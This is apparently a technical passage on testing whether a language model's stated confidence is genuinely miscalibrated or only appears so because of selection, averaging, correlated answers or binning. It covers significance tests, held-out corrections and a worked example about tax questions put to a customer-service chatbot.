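It helps to write the claim down before looking for causes, for example, "With this prompt, the model's stated confidence in its own answers is too high on the tax questions our customers ask." If the test set contains exam questions instead, no analysis of it can settle this claim.

An evaluator's rules for handling missing answers can change the measured calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace refusals and unreadable replies with a random option and a confidence of 25%, because leaving them out would make models that refuse hard questions look better. But a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so the replacements are calibrated by construction. If a model refuses a quarter of the questions and is overconfident by 20 points on the others, it will appear overconfident by only 15 points overall.

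The evaluator then plots a separate curve for each model, topic and language. Pooling calibrated groups can't create a gap, so these curves mainly reveal errors that cancel out in the pooled curve. If the system averages several predictions, the evaluator plots each member of the average separately. If it selects the best of n answers, the evaluator plots the scores of single answers. If these curves all lie on the diagonal and the combined one doesn't, the combining step caused the gap.

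### Simulate a calibrated forecaster

A simulation shows what the analysis would do to a forecaster that is calibrated by construction:

1. Start with all the confidences, including those of answers that the evaluator later removed.
2. For each confidence p, draw a right answer with probability p and a wrong one otherwise.
3. Repeat the rest of the analysis, including selection, grouping and binning.
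4. Do this 1,000 times and compare the real curve with the simulated ones.

In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) use resampling of this kind to add consistency bars to a calibration curve. Each bar shows where a bin's accuracy would usually fall if the forecasts were calibrated. For 100 answers with confidence 0.8, the 95% bar runs from about 72% to 88%. The bars apply to one bin at a time, so in a ten-bin plot, a calibrated model has a 40% chance of at least one point outside its bar.

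Evaluators can test the whole curve at once by comparing its ECE with the simulated ones. The ten answers in the first section have an ECE of 0.25. A calibrated model with the same confidences would have an ECE at least that high 21% of the time, so these answers are very weak evidence of miscalibration, even though the gap at 0.9 is 30 points.

If the individual confidences are no longer available, the evaluator can draw them from a distribution that resembles the published ones. Roelofs and colleagues did this for an image classifier, simulating a million samples of 200 answers.

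Selection is harder to simulate. If the evaluator kept only the questions that another model failed, the simulation has to include how often both models fail the same question. Simulating only the remaining questions assumes that the evaluated model's right and wrong answers were equally likely to be kept, which is often the point in dispute.

### Averages need a joint model

Drawing outcomes from an averaged forecast assumes that the average is calibrated, but an average of calibrated forecasts usually isn't. In the two-model example from the section on averaging, the event happens 94% of the time when both models give 0.8. An evaluator who draws outcomes with probability 0.8 will get a simulated frequency close to 80%, and might attribute the 14-point difference to miscalibrated models, although both are calibrated.

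Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that whether a combination is calibrated depends on the joint distribution of the outcome and all the forecasts. A simulation therefore has to draw these together. In the example, it can draw the outcome first and then each model's forecast given that outcome, with some overlap between the models' evidence:

| Questions on which the models share evidence | Models disagree | Event happens when both give 0.8 |
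|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 94% |
| Half | 16% | 86% |
| All | 0% | 80% |

The models in the example disagree on 32% of questions, so only the first row fits the data. Real forecasts take many values, and several joint models may fit them about equally well. In that case the evaluator should report the range of results.

The Brier score provides a check that needs no simulation. If the members are calibrated, the average's actual score is lower than its implied score by twice their mean disagreement D, as the section on averaging explained. A larger difference would suggest that the members are themselves underconfident, and a smaller one would suggest that they are overconfident.

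### Repeated and related answers

Consistency bars and standard errors usually assume that answers are independent. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) warn in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* that their uncertainty bands make this kind of assumption. Asking a model the same question ten times doesn't give ten independent answers, because a model that misunderstands the question will often fail every time.

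Suppose an evaluator asks each question m times, and the errors (outcome minus confidence) of two answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ. The answers are then worth

number of answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 200 questions, ten runs and a correlation of 0.8, the 2,000 answers are worth 2,000 ÷ 8.2, or about 244. At 80% accuracy, a gap of 3 points would be 3.4 standard errors from zero if all 2,000 answers were independent, but it is really only 1.2. The same formula applies to related questions, such as several about one document:

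| Data | Correlation | Worth in independent answers | A 3-point gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 unrelated questions, asked once | 0 | 2,000 | 3.4 |
| 100 topics with 20 questions each | 0.1 | 690 | 2.0 |
| 200 questions, asked 3 times | 0.8 | 231 | 1.1 |
| 200 questions, asked 10 times | 0.8 | 244 | 1.2 |
| 200 questions, asked any number of times | 0.8 | at most 250 | at most 1.2 |

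Extra runs add very little when the correlation is high, while even a weak correlation matters if the groups are large.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues report the standard deviation of each score across three runs of the same 200 questions. If the correlation were 0.8 and accuracy 80%, accuracy would vary by about 1.3 points from run to run. But the three-run average would vary by about 2.6 points from one set of 200 questions to another. Narrow error bars across runs show that a result is repeatable on the same questions, not that it would hold for new ones.

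Resampling by question gives a better standard error. The evaluator draws 200 questions with replacement, takes all the answers to each, recalculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these gaps estimates the standard error. If several models answered the same questions, the evaluator takes every model's answers to each question drawn. If the questions are related, the evaluator draws whole topics or documents instead of single questions.

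A simulation of a calibrated model has to correlate its draws in the same way. It can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and count an answer as right if the number is below the model's confidence in that answer. If it uses one number for all the answers to a question on 80% of the questions, and a separate number for each answer on the rest, the correlation is 0.8 when the confidences are equal.

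Weather forecasters have the same problem, because windy hours tend to follow one another. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010) proved in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* that such correlation affects how far even a perfectly reliable forecaster's curve deviates from the diagonal. They developed a resampling method that preserves the correlation over time. In simulations, its consistency bars had the intended coverage much more often than bars computed by assuming independence.

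### Significance tests and their power

A significance test calculates how often a calibrated forecaster would produce a result at least as extreme as the real one. Its power is the chance that it detects a genuine fault. For confidences near 0.8, a two-sided test of the overall gap at the 5% level needs about 125 independent answers to detect a 10-point gap with 80% power, about 500 for a 5-point gap, and about 1,400 for a 3-point gap. With the 200 questions asked ten times, the test would detect a 3-point gap only 22% of the time.

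The overall gap misses errors that cancel. Spiegelhalter's test, published in 1986, compares the actual Brier score with the score that the forecasts imply:

z = Σ(Y − p)(1 − 2p) ÷ √[Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p)].

The top of the fraction equals the sum of (Y − p)² minus the sum of p(1 − p). If the forecasts are calibrated and the cases are independent, z follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. A positive z means the forecasts are too extreme, and a negative z means they are too cautious. If a model gives each of 1,000 answers a 0.8 probability of being right and 760 are right, z is 24 ÷ 7.6, or about 3.2.

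z is −9.2 for the two-model average and 0 for each member. The test correctly detects that the average is miscalibrated, but we can't infer anything about the members from that result.

The factor 1 − 2p gives most weight to confidences near 0 and 1, which *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes as an advantage. But errors at 0.5 get no weight, and errors at other confidences can cancel. For example, if a model is overconfident by 10 points on 1,000 answers at 0.7 and underconfident by 5 points on 1,000 answers at 0.9, z is exactly 0, although ECE is 0.075. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) notes that the test measures calibration only in a global sense.

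Some studies of the power of Spiegelhalter's test don't apply to language models. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, compared more than 20 tests with 10,000 simulations per scenario. Spiegelhalter's test almost never rejected a correct model, but it also missed real faults. However, they tested each model on the data they had fitted it to. Fitting makes forecasts and outcomes match on average, which leaves little miscalibration for the test to detect. A language model's confidences usually don't come from fitting the test data, so the test should work better on them. It may still be weaker than some alternatives. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes experiments that deliberately made a calibrated classifier worse. In these, Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker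 evidence of the fault than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which adds up squared gaps over bins.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also describe a regression test, which fits a straight line in log odds:

log odds of being right = α + β × log odds of p.

A calibrated model has intercept α = 0 and slope β = 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. For the two-model average, the slope is 2. Selection with a constant retention ratio changes α but leaves β at 1, so the two values can help identify the cause. They aren't conclusive, because genuine overconfidence can also shift all the log odds by the same amount. The test also misses curved errors when the best-fitting straight line still lies on the diagonal.

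Tests on cumulative plots need neither bins nor a straight line. For 1,000 calibrated answers with confidence near 0.8, the running total that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use moves more than 0.028 from zero at any point only 5% of the time. The cumulative test therefore needs a slightly larger steady gap than a test of the overall gap, which has a threshold of 0.025, but it can also detect some errors that cancel overall. According to *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), in the limit of very large samples, binned ECE needs far more data than cumulative scores to reach the same power.

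*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for errors of unknown width. The test calculates the squared gaps with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and subtracts the expected noise each time. It rejects calibration if any result is too large for a calibrated model, using stricter thresholds to allow for the number of bin counts tried. Lee and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds by simulation because their theoretical ones can be too cautious.

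The T-Cal paper tested a simpler version of its method on a simulated forecaster whose errors alternated rapidly between overconfidence and underconfidence. This version uses a single number of bins, chosen from the sample size and the smoothness of the errors, which was known in the simulation. With samples of 2,000 to 10,000, it missed the miscalibration less often than ECE with a fixed number of bins or the regression test. More data didn't help those two methods, because the errors were narrower than a bin and cancelled out. This example suits T-Cal particularly well. If a model were overconfident by the same amount everywhere, a test of the overall gap between confidence and accuracy would be more powerful.

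Lee and colleagues also show why we can't tell from ECE alone whether a calibration error is significant. After recalibrating image classifiers on CIFAR-10, they found that one with an ECE of 1.13% passed the test, while another with 0.62% failed. A small gap can be significant when noise is low. For example, with 5,000 answers at a confidence of 0.99, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is more than four standard errors.

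A classifier can pass a calibration test and still be miscalibrated. Lee and colleagues suggest treating a classifier that passes as calibrated until there is evidence to the contrary, but that is risky when the sample is small. A confidence interval for the gap is more informative. If the 95% interval runs from −1 to +1 point, large overall miscalibration is unlikely. If it runs from −2 to +8 points, the data are consistent with both no gap and a large one.

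### How strong would selection have to be?

If chance can't explain a gap, the evaluator can divide the odds of the observed accuracy by the odds of the confidence to get the retention ratio that would explain it. If a model gives a confidence of 0.8 and is right 65% of the time, the ratio is 1.86 ÷ 4, or 0.46. Selection could explain the gap only if wrong answers were about 2.2 times as likely as right ones to stay in the data.

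Some such ratio exists for almost every gap, so the calculation alone excuses nothing. The evaluator needs evidence of the actual ratio. If the removed answers still exist, grading a random sample of them will provide it. Otherwise, the number of removed answers sets a limit, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam. In the worst case, every removed answer was right. If selection removed a share d of the answers with confidence p, a calibrated model's expected accuracy can't fall below

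(p − d) ÷ (1 − d).

Removing 10% of the answers at 0.8 can therefore lower accuracy to no lower than 78%. To lower it to 65%, the evaluator would have to remove at least 43% of them, so a few unreadable replies can't explain a gap of 15 points.

### Test a correction on fresh data

The strongest evidence of a genuine fault comes from trying to repair it. The evaluator fits a correction on one sample, such as "lower 0.9 to 0.84", and applies it to a different sample from the population in the claim. Let p be the original confidence, q the corrected one and c the true accuracy at p. The expected improvement in the Brier score is

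mean of (p − c)² − mean of (q − c)².

If the model is calibrated, the first term is zero and the correction can't help on average. A reliable improvement therefore means that the original confidences were miscalibrated. The size of the improvement is also a lower bound on the squared calibration error, because an imperfect correction removes only part of that error.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the ordinary calibration error, which uses absolute gaps. The method divides the data into five parts, fits a correction on four and applies it to the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. For each answer, it records confidence minus outcome if the correction lowers the confidence, and outcome minus confidence if the correction raises it. The estimate is the average of these numbers.

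If a correction fitted on other data lowers confidences of 0.8, and the model gets 70 of 100 new answers at 0.8 right, the estimated error is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.10. For a calibrated model, the expected estimate is 0 whether the correction raises or lowers confidence, so there is no noise floor before negative totals are set to 0. Only the direction of the correction has to be right. A wrong direction lowers the estimate, so V-ECE never exceeds the true error on average. Separate totals for lowered and raised confidences show how much of the error is overconfidence and how much is underconfidence, at least for confidences above 0.5.

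This method can also detect consistent miscalibration more easily than the Brier score can. If a model reports 0.8 confidence on 1,000 new answers and is right 75% of the time, correcting its confidence to 0.75 improves the Brier score by 0.0025, or 1.8 standard errors. The V-ECE average is 0.05, or 3.7 standard errors.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 binary classifiers. They learned a realistic calibration curve for each one and drew new outcomes from it, so they knew the true error. For absolute gaps, most methods that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of samples, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of V-ECE. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error, but a simpler method, ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, was about as accurate. The classifiers used tabular data, so the figures may differ for language models.

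Dividing a biased dataset into parts doesn't remove the bias. If a benchmark contains mostly questions that models fail, a correction fitted on four fifths of it will improve scores on the last fifth, even for a model that is calibrated on the full range of questions. The correction has to be tested on a fresh sample drawn from the questions as they were before selection. All the answers to one question must also stay in the same part, or the correction can be fitted to questions that are later used to test it.

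A correction can fail on fresh data even when the original confidences are wrong, because it may be too strong, poorly fitted or based on a biased sample. A correction that uses only confidence also can't repair opposite errors in different groups. The evaluator can look for such errors by letting the correction use topic or language as well.

### Signatures of the main artifacts

| Source of the gap | Typical signature | Deciding check | What a genuine fault would show |
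|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting bins at their midpoints | Gap equals the distance from the midpoint to the bin's mean confidence | Plot each bin at its mean confidence | The gap remains |
| Sampling noise | Gaps of both signs, largest in thin bins | Simulate a calibrated model, or collect more questions | The same gaps return with new questions |
| Repeated or related answers | A small gap looks highly significant | Resample whole questions or topics | The gap is still significant |
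| Averaging forecasts | Underconfidence that grows with disagreement | Plot each member; compare with 2D | The members have gaps too |
| Choosing the most confident answer | Overconfidence that grows with the number of candidates | Test single answers before the choice | Single answers are overconfident |
| Keeping questions that models fail | Largest gaps for the models used as filters | Draw a random sample from before the filter | The sample shows a gap |
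| Dropping missing replies | Gap changes with the rule for missing replies | Retry them, or calculate the worst case | The gap survives every plausible rule |
| Defining difficulty by the results | Underconfidence on "easy" questions, overconfidence on "hard" ones | Define difficulty in advance or by separate attempts | The pattern remains |
| Reweighting to equal accuracy | Gap appears only after reweighting | Plot the unweighted answers | The unweighted curve has a gap |
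| Wrong answer keys | Many confident answers marked wrong | Have experts check the keys without seeing the model's answers | The gap remains after corrections |

The shape of a biased curve suggests a cause but doesn't establish it, because different causes can produce similar curves. Overconfidence on a filtered benchmark, for example, can come from selection, errors in the answer key and genuine miscalibration all at once.

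### A suspicious curve from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to replace its old chatbot with a new model and wants to know if it can trust the model's confidence on customers' tax questions. It has 3,000 past questions, but verified answers to only the 945 that customers escalated to a human expert. The new model answers all 3,000 questions once and gives a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6:

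| Confidence | All questions | With verified answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 580 | 420 | 72% | +0.18 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 365 | 135 | 37% | +0.23 |

The forecaster is the new model with the company's prompt, the event is a correct answer, and the population is all tax questions from customers. The data cover only the escalated questions, so they don't yet support a claim about the whole population.

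The questions arrived by email and chat, and both sources give similar curves. The company didn't average any forecasts, and each confidence value has its own bin. In simulations of a calibrated model on the 945 questions, the 95% bars for accuracy run from 88% to 92% at 0.9 confidence and from 55% to 65% at 0.6. The real accuracies are far outside these ranges, so chance can't explain the gaps.

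Selection could explain the observed curve. A calibrated model would have been right on 1,800 of the 2,000 questions at 0.9 confidence and wrong on 200. Customers would then have to have escalated 420 of the right answers (23%) and 160 of the wrong ones (80%). At 0.6, the required rates are about 23% and 58%. These rates are plausible because customers may well escalate questions that are hard for any chatbot.

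The company therefore draws 3,000 new questions at random, at most one per customer, and pays experts to answer them all. It fits a correction on half of them and tests it on the other half:

| Confidence | Right in the first half | Corrected confidence | Right in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 840 of 1,000 | 0.84 | 845 of 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 270 of 500 | 0.54 | 265 of 500 |

In the second half, the correction improves the Brier score by 0.0036 (standard error 0.0013), from 0.1740 to 0.1704. The calculation behind V-ECE gives a calibration error of 0.06 (standard error 0.011). So the model is genuinely overconfident by about 6 points on customers' questions.

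Selection caused the rest of the original gaps. Comparing the accuracies in the two datasets gives a retention ratio of about 1/2, which means customers were about twice as likely to escalate a question the model got wrong as one it got right. If the company had used the escalated questions to correct the model's confidence, lowering 0.9 to 0.72 and 0.6 to 0.37, the Brier score on the new questions would have worsened to 0.189. But if the company wants to use the model only for escalated questions, the original gaps of 18 and 23 points are the relevant ones.

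### Explaining away a genuine fault

An evaluator who knows about these artifacts can also misuse that knowledge. Wider bins, a different rule for missing replies or an assumed retention ratio can each make a gap smaller, and the evaluator can usually give a respectable reason for each choice. If five independent analyses each detect a genuine fault 80% of the time, the chance that at least one misses it is 67%. Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, so the real chance is usually lower, but reporting only the analysis that shows no gap would still be misleading.

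The best protection is to choose the analysis before seeing the results and to publish the unadjusted curve alongside any adjusted one. Each adjustment also needs its own evidence. An evaluator who blames selection should show that right answers were missing from the data more often than wrong ones of equal confidence. Showing that such a pattern would make the model look calibrated isn't enough.

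Evaluators can also check that their procedure can still detect miscalibration. They simulate a model that is overconfident by 10 points, run the whole analysis on it and see how much of the gap remains. If the remaining gap is close to zero, the procedure would make almost any model look well calibrated.
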